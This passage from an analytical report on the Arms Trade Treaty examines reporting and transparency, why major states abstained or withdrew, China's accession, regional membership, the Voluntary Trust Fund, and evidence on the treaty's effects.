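| Other contents | None required | Weapons held, and weapons bought from national industry | Refusals of dual-use exports to non-members |
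| Who can read it | The public, unless the government closes it | The public | Members |

The legal duty to report seems to make some difference. By 5 October 2025, 72 of the 113 States Parties that owed an ATT report for 2024 had filed one, while the Register had 68 reports from the UN's 193 members. Of those 68, 62 came from States Parties to the ATT and six from Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine, so the Register adds a few important countries that are not party to the treaty. Neither the United States nor Russia had reported to the Register.

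A government can also tick a box on its ATT report to let the Secretariat forward it to the UN for the Register, and 41 of the 70 governments that had reported on 2025 did so. A UN expert group found in 2025 that this arrangement had affected the level of reporting from regions that had sent few reports in the 2010s, particularly Africa and Latin America.

Wassenaar's exchange gives outsiders no information about individual sales, but it gives members notice of dual-use exports that other governments have refused. An ATT report shows what a government sold or licensed, but not what it refused or why it approved the exports it did. In March 2026, some delegations suggested that governments voluntarily add refusals and revoked licences to their reports, and the chair answered that governments were already free to do so.

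### What researchers do with the public reports

Control Arms runs the ATT Monitor, which analyses the public reports and publishes a profile of each country that files one. In *Agenda Item 6* (2026), its statement to the August conference, Control Arms judged that only 23 per cent of States Parties, about 26 countries, had filed a 2024 report detailed enough to be "meaningfully transparent". That is roughly half of those that reported publicly. More governments than in the previous year had separated their figures by type of weapon and stated whether they were reporting licences or deliveries.

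Comparing a report with other sources can expose omissions. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021, although the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, ranked it as the world's tenth-largest importer of small arms and light weapons. The United Kingdom began reporting imports of major weapons for 2022 and of small arms for 2024. It is unclear whether criticism caused the change, but outsiders could see the gap only because the British reports were public.

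Much of this research assesses the quality of reporting rather than the decisions behind the exports. A public report may show that a government sent artillery to a country at war, which gives a member of parliament a reason to ask about the risk assessment, but the report does not include that assessment.

*Reviewing the Arms Trade Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), proposes using the reports in a voluntary peer review. Two other states would examine a country's initial and annual reports, and all three would agree on a list of gaps, good practices and needs for help. This would give officials a clearer reason to compile the reports. It would do more for governments that have trouble reporting than for those that prefer not to, since they could decline the review.

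### The closed forum on diversion

An annual report would not normally record the theft of rifles after delivery. In 2020 the States Parties set up the Diversion Information Exchange Forum to discuss such cases. The ATT Secretariat invites only States Parties and signatories to the forum, so campaign groups and journalists cannot attend.

There are good reasons to hold these discussions in private. Publicity could warn a trafficker that the police are watching his shell company, and a government may be more willing to admit that its own soldiers sold weapons if the admission stays out of the newspapers. But privacy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the forum works. The August 2026 conference did not name the states it thanked for presenting cases, and its final report does not mention any seizure or arrest resulting from the exchange. The forum could publish the number of cases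 and their outcomes without identifying anyone.

Trafficking routes often run through neighbouring countries, so Brazil and France have proposed regional meetings as well. The ATT Secretariat (2026) held the first in Brasília in June, with EU funding.

Members also have a restricted website for sharing information, the Information Exchange Platform, but they have never used it for that purpose. In a survey for the ATT Secretariat's *Assessment of the online reporting tool and the Information Exchange Platform* (2026), respondents mostly blamed a lack of awareness of the platform or its purpose. Yet 10 of the 18 governments that answered a question about access knew of the platform and could log in. A government with an active case may prefer to call an official it already trusts.

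## Why states abstained from the Arms Trade Treaty, and the choices of the United States and China

The United States, Russia and India are not parties to the ATT, so they owe no reports under it. When the treaty was adopted in 2013, the United States and Russia were the world's two largest arms exporters and India was the largest importer. Russia and India abstained in the vote. The United States voted in favour and signed the treaty, but later decided not to become a party.

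### Two failures of consensus

In 2006 the UN General Assembly voted to start work on an arms trade treaty, and the United States cast the only vote against. The Obama administration reversed that position in 2009 on condition that the negotiators work by consensus. The Assembly agreed, so any government at the conference could block the text.

The United States was among the first states to use the consensus rule to block agreement. According to the United Nations, the first negotiating conference met in New York from 2 to 27 July 2012. On the last day, the American delegation asked for more time. Russia also wanted more time, and the conference closed without a treaty. The General Assembly called a final conference for March 2013, again under the consensus rule.

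On 28 March 2013 the conference president, Peter Woolcott of Australia, put the text forward for adoption. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. The UN's *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* describes the argument that followed. Mexico suggested adopting the text anyway, arguing that the UN had no real definition of "consensus", and Nigeria, Japan, Costa Rica, Chile and Colombia agreed. Syria's delegate read out a UN legal adviser's opinion that consensus meant that no one formally objected. Russia called Mexico's proposal an "unacceptable manipulation".

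Speaking also for eleven other governments, including the United States and the United Kingdom, Kenya proposed sending the text to the General Assembly, which can decide by majority rather than by consensus. The Assembly adopted it on 2 April by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The same three countries voted against it. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2013) reported that Angola and Cape Verde said afterwards that they had meant to vote in favour. Angola's delegate explained that his government had hesitated because it thought a treaty of this importance should be adopted by consensus.

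### What the vote gained and cost

The General Assembly's vote on the ATT resembled one it held in 1996, although Paraguay's delegate called the ATT vote unprecedented. India had blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty in Geneva that year, and Australia took the text to New York, where the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The test-ban treaty has still not entered into force, because 44 named countries, including India, must ratify it first. The ATT needed 50 ratifications from any countries, so those that disliked it could not block it a second time by refusing to ratify. Cuba complained in March 2013 that the 50 did not have to include the main exporters.

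The vote broke no rule, since the consensus requirement applied only to the conference. Mexico's suggestion was more dangerous, because if a conference could declare a consensus over three formal objections, no government could rely on the consensus rule in later negotiations. India's chief negotiator, Sujata Mehta, called the implications "very grave" in a statement collected in *India Opposes ATT, Abstains in Vote* (Mehta, 2013).

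Working by consensus for so long had some benefits. In the debate after the vote, Liechtenstein said the treaty was much stronger than the one governments would have adopted in July 2012, and New Zealand also thought the extra months were worthwhile (United Nations, 2013). *We have an Arms Trade Treaty! But the hard work starts now* (2013), a blog post from the day of the vote, even suggests thanking the United States for blocking the earlier draft.

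Peru's delegate said that negotiators had made major concessions to bring everybody on board. They still did not reach consensus, and the Assembly then adopted the text unchanged, including those concessions. He also worried that the abstentions, though few, came from "major players", and said the treaty would make no difference if the big producers and importers stayed out.

A consensus probably would not have brought many of the abstaining states into the treaty. Russia had said it would neither block the text nor support it, and India's delegation asked the conference to record that taking part was not an endorsement. Both could have let the treaty through without joining it. A yes vote has not always led to membership either. Pakistan voted in favour but has never signed, and it complained, as India did, that the text favoured exporters. China, which had objected to the procedure, joined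 seven years after the vote.

### What the abstainers objected to

The abstainers and the three opponents shared many complaints, although they did not all want the same treaty. Kuwait spoke on 28 March for the Arab Group, which includes two of the abstainers, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. It said the treaty could succeed only if it took account of every state's concerns, "not just the exporting countries". It wanted clear definitions, a way to settle disputes, a guarantee against politicized decisions, and a reference to the rights of people under foreign occupation. Indonesia also said the text did not reflect importers' concerns.

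| Complaint | Some of those who made it | What the treaty provides |
|---|---|---|
| Exporters judge importers by subjective criteria | Iran, Nicaragua, the Arab Group | The exporter decides, but must assess the risk in an "objective and non-discriminatory manner" |
| Importers gain no right to buy arms | Iran, Nicaragua | The preamble recognizes an interest in acquiring arms for self-defence, but nobody has a duty to supply them |
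| No express ban on arming non-state groups | India, Russia, Syria, Sudan, Belarus | The same tests apply whoever receives the arms |
| Aggression is not a named ground for refusal | Iran, Syria, Cuba, Nicaragua | The exporter must consider whether the arms would undermine peace and security |
| Gifts and loans are left out | India | They are not mentioned |

The complaint about subjective criteria came from experience. American sanctions after India's 1998 nuclear tests delayed parts for the Indian navy's Sea King helicopters, and the United States restricted arms sales to Indonesia for years over East Timor. Governments that had lost supplies did not want a treaty that would give exporters a respectable legal reason to withhold them again. Belarus similarly said that the treaty's language on human rights was not agreed UN language and was open to abuse.

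Russia's main objection was that the treaty did not ban supplying arms to non-state groups, such as rebels and terrorists. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, complained about this omission, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Warns It May Not Sign Landmark UN Arms Treaty* (2013). The Russian delegation had called it "a huge gap" the week before. India raised the same objection, and Syria claimed that more than 120 countries had asked for wording about "unauthorized end users".

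The war in Syria made this hard to settle. Syria's delegate said that some Arab and Western governments were arming his government's opponents. The Deccan Herald reported a suspicion that the United States and the United Kingdom had kept the ban out of the treaty so that they could supply rebels. An absolute ban would also have stopped states from helping people resist a massacre by their own government.

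Because the treaty doesn't ban arming rebel groups, a State Party may do so if the shipment passes the export assessment, which includes the risk of terrorism. This leaves room for abuse, as Russia argued. But Russia was selective about wanting strict rules. In the same statement, it argued that the treaty's ban on arms for genocide and war crimes should apply only if the exporter had "reliable information" about how the buyer would use them. A year later, Russia was arming separatists in eastern Ukraine.

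The objection about aggression is weaker than it looks. The treaty does not use the word, but an exporter that expects a buyer to invade a neighbour has to consider the effect on peace and security. Iceland said after the vote that undermining peace and security was one of the consequences that could require a state to refuse an export. On that reading, the treaty already covers aggression, though a named prohibition would have left governments less room to argue.

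India's complaint that the treaty omits gifts and loans had more substance, because military aid can do as much harm as a sale. Unnamed Indian sources told The Hindu that the omission resulted from an early deal between China and the European Union. New Zealand declared that it expected the treaty to cover gifts, loans and leases. This is a natural reading, since the treaty's definition of a transfer includes any export, but a government that wants to exempt its military aid can argue that the treaty is only about "trade".

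### India's contracts and Article 26

India was the world's largest arms importer in 2012, with 12 per cent of global imports, according to The Diplomat's *UN Arms Treaty a Sore Spot for India's Military* (2013). Mehta said that India could not accept a treaty that let exporters take "unilateral force majeure measures" against importers "without consequences". Force majeure is a contract term that excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from delivering.

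Suppose India orders 100 artillery guns from a French company and pays for 60 in advance. After 40 have arrived, the French government decides there is an overriding risk of war crimes and refuses a licence for the rest. The company claims force majeure because its government has forbidden the delivery. India has paid for 20 guns it does not have, its regiments are short of equipment, and it may be unable to collect the penalties for late delivery.

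India wanted wording that would stop an exporter from using the treaty to escape those penalties. Indian sources told The Hindu that they had agreed on wording with their main partners, but that the reference to "contracts" was missing from the final draft.

What remained became Article 26. *Article 26* (2021), a Cambridge University Press chapter, gives the wording and notes that the subject was controversial because some people thought it could undermine the whole treaty. Article 26(1) preserves a State Party's obligations under other present or future international agreements, "where those obligations are consistent with this Treaty". Article 26(2) bars anyone from citing the treaty "as grounds for voiding defence cooperation agreements concluded between States Parties".

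Article 26(2) does very little for India, because it protects only agreements between States Parties and India is not one. If India joined, France could not use the treaty to cancel their defence cooperation agreement, but it could still refuse a licence for the remaining guns. An opinion article in The Hindu called the lack of protection for contracts shocking. It suggested that the clause may have been meant for agreements within NATO or between the United States and Israel, but the clause does not cover US-Israeli agreements because neither country has become a party.

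Campaigners had the opposite fear. Oxfam's *Finishing the job*, a critique of the 2012 draft, warned that governments could bypass the treaty by labelling all their arms sales "defence cooperation agreements". The ICRC warned that the same draft might let a State Party make agreements that conflicted with its treaty obligations. The condition in Article 26(1) largely addresses the ICRC's concern. It also makes the loophole Oxfam described hard to use, because an agreement to sell arms does not remove the exporter's duty to assess each export.

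India can protect itself better through its contracts than through the treaty. It could insist that a refused licence does not count as force majeure, or that the seller must repay the advance at once. A buyer of India's size has the bargaining power to get such terms, though smaller importers have less. The Hindu reported that France and Russia had promised to keep the treaty out of future contracts. France could promise to compensate India, but as a State Party it could not promise to approve an export that the treaty forbids.

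The danger to existing orders is also smaller than India suggested. France would not have to reassess a licence it had already granted, so it could let a licensed delivery continue if the risk changed. India's problem arises mainly when a long contract needs several licences. According to its Permanent Mission, India later told the UN that it was still assessing the treaty, and it has not joined.

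### Whether the treaty favours exporters

Mehta said that "the weight of obligations is tilted against importing States". This is wrong if it means that importers have more to do, because exporters have much heavier duties. The treaty also entitles an importing State Party to ask about a pending or actual licence for arms it is due to receive, and an exporter must provide appropriate information on request, subject to its own laws.

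The complaint makes more sense as one about power, since an exporter can refuse to sell and an importer cannot overturn the refusal. But exporters already had this power before the treaty. In October 2013, before the treaty came into force, the United States withheld F-16 aircraft and Apache helicopters from Egypt after the army had overthrown the president. The United States has never been bound by the treaty's requirement to judge buyers without discrimination. An importer is at least no worse off buying from an exporter that accepts this requirement than from one that does not.

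The treaty may still make refusals more common or easier to defend, as the abstainers feared. The British lawsuits over Saudi Arabia's bombing of Yemen show how a campaign group can use such standards to challenge a sale that both governments want. Whether that counts against the treaty depends on whether the buyer is likely to misuse the weapons.

Many arms importers thought they would gain from the treaty. Côte d'Ivoire, speaking for the West African states, supported the text because unregulated weapons had devastated the region. It regretted that the text had no rule on unauthorized users and wanted a wider scope. Madagascar's delegate said her people needed the treaty "more than ever before". Tanzania spoke of deaths and displacement around Africa's Great Lakes. These governments buy most of their weapons abroad, but they were more worried about guns reaching militias than about an exporter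 refusing to supply their armies.

Latin American governments were divided. Paraguay said that the text served both importers and exporters, and Guatemala called it balanced though imperfect. According to the United Nations, Bolivia abstained because it thought the treaty too favorable to the arms industry, whose profits it said had been put before human suffering. Bolivia wanted exporters to have less freedom to sell arms, which would have made the treaty even harder for India to accept, because India wanted them to have less freedom to refuse sales.

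Morocco voted for the treaty despite reservations about its balance, and said that exporters now had a specific responsibility to apply it fairly and transparently. The treaty gives an importer few means of holding exporters to this. Two States Parties in a dispute must consult each other, but they go to arbitration only if both agree.

### The American signature and its repudiation

The United States co-sponsored the resolution that adopted the treaty. Its delegate, Rosemary DiCarlo, said that the treaty set "a floor — not a ceiling" and that the United States already had an effective system of the kind the treaty required. Secretary of State John Kerry signed the treaty on 25 September 2013.

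Ratification needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate, or 67 senators. In March 2013, 53 senators backed a measure against joining the treaty, and in October 50 of them wrote to President Obama to oppose ratification. He did not send the treaty to the Senate until December 2016, a month after his party lost the presidential election, and the Senate never voted on it.

President Trump announced in April 2019, at the annual meeting of the National Rifle Association, that the United States would withdraw its signature. The notice sent to the UN on 18 July ended the US duty as a signatory, under general treaty law, not to undermine the treaty's purpose. The treaty has no procedure for removing a signature, so the ATT Secretariat still counts the United States among the signatories.

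The White House gave several reasons besides gun rights:

- Russia and China had not joined, so the treaty would constrain the United States while its competitors sold freely.
- States Parties would be able to amend the treaty from 2020, possibly in ways the United States could not support.
- Campaign groups were using the treaty in court to challenge governments' decisions on arms exports.

China's accession the next year removed half of the first reason. The second was never strong, because an amendment binds only the states that accept it. The third had some basis, since CAAT's case against British arms sales to Saudi Arabia was then before the Court of Appeal. But the Senate could have declared that the treaty created no rights enforceable in American courts.

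President Biden's administration said in 2021 that it was reviewing its relationship with the treaty, but it never withdrew the notice. In February 2023 it adopted a national policy of refusing arms transfers that would "more likely than not" contribute to atrocities or serious violations of humanitarian law. Some States Parties read the treaty's term "overriding risk" similarly. In April 2025 Trump, back in office, told officials to apply his 2018 policy instead. That policy bars transfers only when the government has actual knowledge that the arms will be used for genocide or certain other grave crimes, which is close to the narrow reading of the treaty's Article 6(3).

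All three administrations therefore kept some version of the treaty's tests in national policy. The main difference is that a president can change such a policy with a signature, as Trump and Biden both did, whereas a treaty would have been harder to drop. Under the treaty, other governments could also have asked the United States to explain itself at the annual conference. The ATT Secretariat does not list an American delegation at the August 2026 meeting.

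### The argument about gun owners

The NRA objects that the treaty covers small arms without exempting civilian firearms. The information an importing country supplies for the exporter's assessment may include documents about the end user, and the treaty encourages countries to keep records of imported arms and their end users. Gun-rights groups fear that a future American government would use these provisions to build a register of people who own imported guns, or that foreign governments would refuse to sell guns to the American market.

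Little in the treaty supports the fear of a gun register. It does not require countries to keep import records, and it does not cover sales within a country. Its preamble reaffirms each state's right to regulate arms within its own territory and acknowledges lawful ownership for recreational, cultural, historical and sporting purposes. The US Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, which include the right to bear arms, and a 1986 federal law forbids a national gun register. Kerry said at the signing that the treaty would not diminish anyone's freedom.

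Staying out of the treaty does very little to protect American gun owners, because an exporter's duties do not depend on whether the buyer's country is a member. A foreign government could refuse to export guns to American shops because of the risk that traffickers would take them to Mexico, for example, whether or not the United States joined.

In March 2013, Iran complained that the text protected individual gun owners to suit the constitution of "only one State". The concession did not win over the gun-rights advocates it was meant to satisfy. The NRA's lobbying arm and the National Association for Gun Rights still sent observers to the conference in August 2026, seven years after the American notice.

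### China's accession

China told the conference on 28 March 2013 that it supported adopting the treaty by consensus, and urged the other delegations to avoid "confrontation and division". It abstained five days later because it opposed pushing an arms-control treaty through by a vote.

In September 2019, two months after the American notice, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced that China had begun the legal steps to join the treaty. China deposited its accession on 6 July 2020, and the treaty took effect for the country that October. Chinese officials presented the decision as support for multilateralism and for order in the arms trade. They said China already exported arms only to sovereign states and judged each sale by whether it served the buyer's legitimate self-defence, harmed regional peace or interfered in the buyer's internal affairs.

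These claims imply that joining would require little change. The timing also suggests that China wanted to present itself as a defender of UN treaties just as the United States, its main rival, was abandoning one. China could also use the treaty's meetings to criticize American arms sales to Taiwan, which it regards as interference in its own affairs.

Joining the treaty gave China new legal duties, and other States Parties can now question it about them. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, requires officials to consider the country's international obligations when they decide on a licence. But the government published a draft of that law in 2017, well before it announced that it would join the treaty, so the treaty was not a major reason for the law.

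Myanmar is the clearest test of China's practice. Tom Andrews, the UN's special rapporteur on human rights there, reported in 2023 that suppliers in China had sent the army about $267 million worth of weapons and related goods since the coup of February 2021. By then the army's attacks on civilians were well documented. Some of the goods were raw materials and dual-use items that the treaty does not cover, so the total does not measure how much of the trade broke the rules. But it is hard to see how an honest assessment of the weapons transfers could have found no overriding risk.

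China may have refused other sales because of the treaty without announcing it. But it publishes neither its assessments nor its refusals, and it withheld its ATT report for 2024 from the public, so the known evidence supports the sceptics. Joining was also politically easy for China's leaders, who needed only the approval of a legislature they control, while an American president would have needed the votes of 67 senators.

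## Regional membership of the Arms Trade Treaty and help for new members

China is one of the few Asian states in the ATT. Only 23 per cent of the states in Asia are States Parties, compared with 93 per cent in Europe. The head of the ATT Secretariat, Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, gives these shares of the states in each region:

| Region | States Parties | Signatories only | Neither |
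|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 93% | 2% | 5% |
| Americas | 81% | 6% | 13% |
| Africa | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Oceania | 47% | 13% | 40% |
| Asia | 23% | 21% | 56% |

Asia includes most of the Middle East in these figures. Even if every Asian signatory ratified the treaty, Asia's share would rise only to 44 per cent.

Membership is much lower in the east of Africa than the continent's average. Tsheole and Foradori (2026), in *Co-Chairs' Report to CSP12*, report that only 2 of the 15 members of the Regional Centre on Small Arms (RECSA), an intergovernmental body for the Great Lakes and the Horn of Africa, have joined the treaty. The two diplomats, from South Africa and Argentina, lead the treaty's working group on universalization.

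Arab membership is low too. Of the Arab League's 22 members, only Lebanon, Mauritania and Palestine attended the August 2026 conference as States Parties. Bahrain, Comoros, Libya and the United Arab Emirates came as signatories, and Qatar and Somalia as observers. This is not a full count of Arab members, because 27 of the treaty's 118 States Parties did not attend.

The treaty's membership is also growing more slowly than it used to. *Universalisation* (2026), from Wilton Park, a British conference centre that hosted talks on the treaty's future, counts only seven new members in five years.

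### How much of the arms trade the members cover

Of the 50 largest arms exporters in 2021 to 2025, 33 were States Parties, 11 were signatories and 5 had not joined, according to Solmirano's analysis of SIPRI data. Wilton Park adds parties and signatories together and describes a "broad uptake across the global arms trade". But the signatories include the United States, which has said it will not become a party.

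States Parties probably account for about 43 per cent of world arms exports. Solmirano divides the top 50 exporters' trade into shares of 48.5, 43 and 8.5 per cent. The United States, a signatory, alone supplies about two fifths of the world's arms exports, so the largest share very probably belongs to the signatories and the next largest to the States Parties.

The three largest import shares are 37.8, 33.6 and 21.4 per cent. Half of the top 50 importers are States Parties, so they probably take between a third and two fifths of the world's imports. SIPRI's data cover only major weapons, so neither estimate includes the trade in rifles and pistols, which matters most to many African members.

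### Why membership varies by region

EU countries had little to change when they joined the Arms Trade Treaty because they already assessed arms exports under common criteria. West African governments wanted the treaty to help keep weapons from reaching militias. Governments elsewhere have had more reasons to hesitate.

In East Africa, RECSA found that governments worried about the treaty's reporting duties and their effect on national security. The fear is partly mistaken, because members may withhold sensitive details or keep the whole report from the public. Explaining this may persuade a defence ministry, but it means promoting the treaty by pointing to a weakness in its transparency. RECSA says its meetings and workshops have eased some concerns, and that several governments have recently said they intend to join. It is also reviewing its regional agreement on small arms to bring it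 closer to standards such as the ATT.

Most Pacific island states do not export arms, though weapons may pass through their ports. The Pacific Islands Forum, the region's main intergovernmental organization, told the working group that these states have limited capacity and are spread over a vast area. A government with a handful of trade officials would have to write a control list, regulate transit and report every year. The Forum and its partners offer model legislation and regional workshops to reduce the work.

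South Asia's difficulties are more political. A Sri Lankan organization, the Forum on Disarmament and Development, mentioned maritime issues, competing priorities and a general sensitivity about discussing security. Sri Lanka's government has talked with civil society groups about joining. Neither India nor Pakistan has joined, and each would probably be reluctant to accept limits that its rival avoids. Among the Arab states, large arms buyers have long feared that exporters would use the treaty to refuse them weapons, and technical help does not remove that fear.

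A government that wants to join the treaty may need its parliament's approval. Laurence Marzal of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, a body of national parliaments, said governments often involve legislators too late. She recommended presenting the treaty to legislators as a way to reduce armed violence, which their voters care about, rather than as a technical instrument.

### Joining before or after changing the law

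The Gambia joined the treaty before all its laws complied with it. A national committee first reviewed the existing controls and identified gaps, and the treaty took effect for the country on 11 September 2024. The government is still working on the legislation, with international help.

Angola, a signatory, instead wants to fill gaps in its laws before it ratifies, so that it can apply the treaty immediately. A legal assessment identified the gaps, and Tsheole and Foradori report that the government is developing a roadmap for ratification.

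Angola's method avoids a period in which a member cannot do what it has promised, but a legal review can give reluctant officials a reason to wait. The Gambia's method suits a country that exports few arms better, because gaps in its export law do little harm while it fills them. A large arms producer would have good reason to legislate first.

The Philippines signed the treaty in 2013 but did not ratify it until 2022. Its officials described problems with the legislative timetable and reconciling the treaty with existing law. Companies worried about the cost of compliance and the risk assessments. Their concern is understandable, since most countries in Asia are outside the treaty and competitors there might not face the same assessments.

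Vanuatu and Ecuador are the newest members. The treaty took effect for Vanuatu on 4 December 2025 and for Ecuador on 26 May 2026. Vanuatu had received a grant from the treaty's trust fund in the 2019 round, years before it became a member. Ecuador stressed the treaty's connection with human rights, on which it has worked with Peru at the UN Human Rights Council.

### How the Voluntary Trust Fund works

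The Voluntary Trust Fund pays for projects that help governments implement the treaty. States Parties can apply for funding, as can signatories and other countries that have shown a "clear and unambiguous political commitment" to join.

According to the ATT Secretariat's *Report on the Work of the ATT Voluntary Trust Fund (VTF)* (2026), 30 countries have given the Fund about $13.7 million since 2016. Japan, Finland and Germany provided about three fifths of this. China is not among the donors.

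A government that wanted money in the 2026 round to write a control list could apply between September 2025 and January 2026. The Secretariat received 34 applications from 24 countries, checked them and drew up a shortlist. A committee of States Parties provisionally approved 13 applications in June. Successful applicants still had to negotiate a grant agreement before starting work, in October at the earliest.

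The committee approved 119 projects in the first nine rounds, from 2017 to 2025. Applicants withdrew 13 of these, so the Fund supported the other 106, in 48 countries. By July 2026, 87 were complete, 15 were still running and 4 had stopped early. The average budget was about $96,000.

Governments have used the money to train officials, draft laws, set up licensing systems and buy machines for marking or destroying guns. A partner organization helped in about seven out of ten projects, often by writing the application or providing technical experts.

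About two thirds of the Fund's projects were in Africa and a sixth in the Americas. Asia and Oceania received much less, although the working group on universalization has made the Asia-Pacific its priority. The Secretariat does not attribute this distribution to a documented decision about priorities. The Fund responds to applications, so a region that sends few will receive little. The Secretariat suggests promoting the Fund in more of the languages that officials in those regions use.

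### What the 2026 evaluation found

In its evaluation of the Fund's first ten years, the ATT Secretariat reports that projects trained more than 5,000 people, destroyed over 5,000 weapons and helped draft or amend more than 15 laws and regulations. Recipients gave their projects average scores of 4.8 out of 5 for relevance, 4.6 for effectiveness and 4.3 for efficiency.

These scores are weak evidence of success. Recipients rated their own projects, and some may have hoped for another grant. The Secretariat also runs the Fund it was evaluating. The practical results are more useful, though still hard to interpret. About four fifths of the recipient countries have filed an initial report on their control systems, which is about the same share as among all States Parties that owe one. The comparison is rough, because some recipients are not members and many probably started with weaker systems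 than the average member.

Seven countries that received grants from the Fund later joined the treaty. The Secretariat presents this as a lasting result, but some might have joined without a grant. In East Africa, RECSA has helped with Fund projects in Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, South Sudan, Sudan and Tanzania since 2019, and none of the six has joined. Applying to the Fund is therefore a poor predictor of membership, even though countries outside the treaty must show a commitment to joining to receive money.

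Projects had more lasting effects when they left behind a permanent institution, such as a national authority responsible for arms transfers. The effects were less lasting when projects depended on one official, who might leave after an election. In one case, the defence ministry would have to take over the costs of fuel, maintenance and staff, and the recipient rated the project's sustainability as only moderate.

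Many delays had more mundane causes. Grant negotiations could last six months or more, and 42 of the 106 projects needed extra time. Some banks blocked payments because the paperwork contained the words "arms trade". The Secretariat wants to tell applicants about the banking requirements when it invites proposals, so they can open an account before winning a grant.

Contributions are falling, and the Fund can no longer support every proposal. The Secretariat suggests that States Parties could choose a specific focus for future rounds, such as control lists or reporting. This would probably make the results easier to measure, but a country with a different need would have to seek help elsewhere.

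### EU projects and sponsored delegates

The European Union pays for a separate support project that the ATT Secretariat runs. In October and November 2025, the project held workshops in Zambia and Geneva to train experts who could advise their own regions. The Secretariat has also used EU money to develop an online course on annual reporting, which it planned to release in September 2026. Local experts could make a country less dependent on foreign consultants, though they may leave their posts, as other officials do.

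A sponsorship programme pays for flights, hotels and meals so that officials can attend the treaty's meetings in Geneva. The Secretariat checks the applicants and shows a shortlist to the donors for comment before making the final selection. This gives donors some influence over who attends, but without their money many small countries would have no delegate from the capital. The programme can also sponsor officials from countries considering membership.

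### Regional champions and unpaid contributions

The working group's plan for attracting new members relied on "regional champions", States Parties that would ask their neighbours what was stopping them from joining. Tsheole and Foradori were supposed to lead the champions, and they admit that the group has been difficult to start. When they asked delegations in March 2026 how to carry out the plan better, nobody asked to speak. The plan expires in August 2027.

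The idea of having countries volunteer as champions was reasonable, since a Kenyan official might trust a neighbour's account of the reporting duties more than a European donor's. But being a champion takes staff time, and the volunteering country gets little in return.

Unpaid contributions are a more immediate problem. Every State Party owes an annual share of the treaty's budget, separate from any gift to the trust fund. The shares are not large for a rich country. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada's assessed contribution to Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat* records a payment of $65,000. The August 2026 conference again expressed concern about arrears and warned that they put essential activities, including future meetings, at risk. The Secretariat had sent two rounds of reminders that year, and the ATT Management Committee (2026) had overseen a search for cheaper interpreters and more suitable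 venues.

Some governments may not pay what they owe because the right officials are not talking to each other. While visiting a country with a Fund project, the Fund's chair helped put the official responsible for the treaty in touch with the finance ministry, which then paid the country's arrears. States in arrears can also arrange a payment plan. Neither remedy will help much if a government does not think the treaty is worth paying for.

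### The five-year strategy

States Parties hope that a five-year strategy will give this work clearer priorities. The United Kingdom's *Proposal for the Eleventh Conference of States Parties (CSP11)* aimed to have one by the August 2026 conference. States Parties instead set a deadline of August 2027, when a British ambassador, David Riley, will preside over that year's conference.

The five-year strategy for the ATT is so far only a list of ideas. The *Proposed Draft Elements for a Five-Year Strategy for the ATT* (2026), from the ATT Extended Bureau, a group of the treaty's office-holders, covers seven areas, including risk assessment, reporting, universalization and assistance. It is explicitly neither a draft strategy nor a negotiated text. One possible topic is notifying other members when a government refuses an export. Members of the MTCR and Wassenaar already do this for some goods.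 It could help fill one of the ATT's main gaps, though the strategy would create no new legal duties.

Delegations have asked for a small number of achievable goals. Saferworld asked, "Who ultimately decides how to narrow down?" The office-holders answered that States Parties will decide by consensus. That may make it hard to drop any topic, because any government can defend the one it favours.

### More members or better controls

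New members can strengthen the treaty even if they export nothing. A transit state that joins and starts checking cargo can close a trafficking route, and an importing state can help exporters assess their sales. But membership brings these benefits only if the state has officials to do this work.

Many existing members also have basic work to do, such as regulating parts and components. Control Arms wants the strategy to identify which of the treaty's provisions members are failing to apply and what is preventing them. Several delegations said that universalization should mean better implementation as well as more members. Others wanted to concentrate on countries important to arms supply chains.

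The two aims overlap when a grant helps a signatory write the law it needs in order to ratify. But the Fund had only $2.3 million uncommitted in July 2026, enough for about 24 average-sized projects, so it has to choose. The largest exporters and importers outside the treaty have political objections that a $96,000 grant will not change. The money would probably do more good in existing members with weak controls, and in signatories such as Angola that have already identified the laws they need to change.

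## Whether the open instruments change what states do

A government can join the ATT or the Hague Code without changing what it does. ATT membership matters only if the government refuses an export it would otherwise have approved, or passes a law that makes refusals more likely. Under the Hague Code, it has to announce a launch it would otherwise have kept quiet about. An open instrument can also increase the political pressure on a country that refuses to cooperate, even if that country has never joined. China faced mild pressure of this kind in August 2026, when 41 governments publicly asked for longer notice after its Pacific missile test.

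All these effects depend on what the government would have done anyway, which nobody can observe directly.

### The states that join

The political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1996 that governments usually comply with treaties because they tend to join the ones they already comply with. The ATT's early members fit this argument. In *Determinants of Treaty Adoption*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Saldner (2016) examined which states had joined by July 2016, when 84 had ratified. The ratifiers tended to have good recent human-rights records, at home and in their arms trade. States that traded more arms, especially large importers, were less likely to join, as were those that traded heavily with likely violators of the treaty. Close ties with international organizations and with the treaty's supporters greatly weakened this reluctance.

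Comparing members with non-members would therefore overstate the treaty's effect. Suppose members send 5 per cent of their arms exports to governments with terrible human-rights records, and non-members send 15 per cent. If the members were already at 5 per cent before they joined, joining the treaty did not lower their share.

A better study would follow both groups over time. If the members' share fell from 8 to 5 per cent while the non-members' fell from 17 to 15, the treaty might account for one percentage point of the members' three-point fall. Even that could overstate the treaty's effect, because a newly elected government might join the treaty and cut off an abusive customer for the same political reasons.

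### What the trade data can show

There seems to be no reliable estimate of how much joining the ATT changes a country's exports. Saldner thought in 2016 that the treaty was too new for such a test. The Stimson Center, looking back after ten years, still considered it too early to analyse the wider impact, and noted that the treaty contains no numerical measures of success.

The closest evidence concerns embargoes. The economist Adelaide Baronchelli studied exports of small arms and light weapons between 9,275 pairs of countries from 1990 to 2017. She used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies and the distance between them, to test whether sales to embargoed countries fell below the predicted level. Embargoes in general reduced these exports by 33 per cent. EU embargoes reduced them by 37 per cent, while UN embargoes had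 no statistically significant effect.

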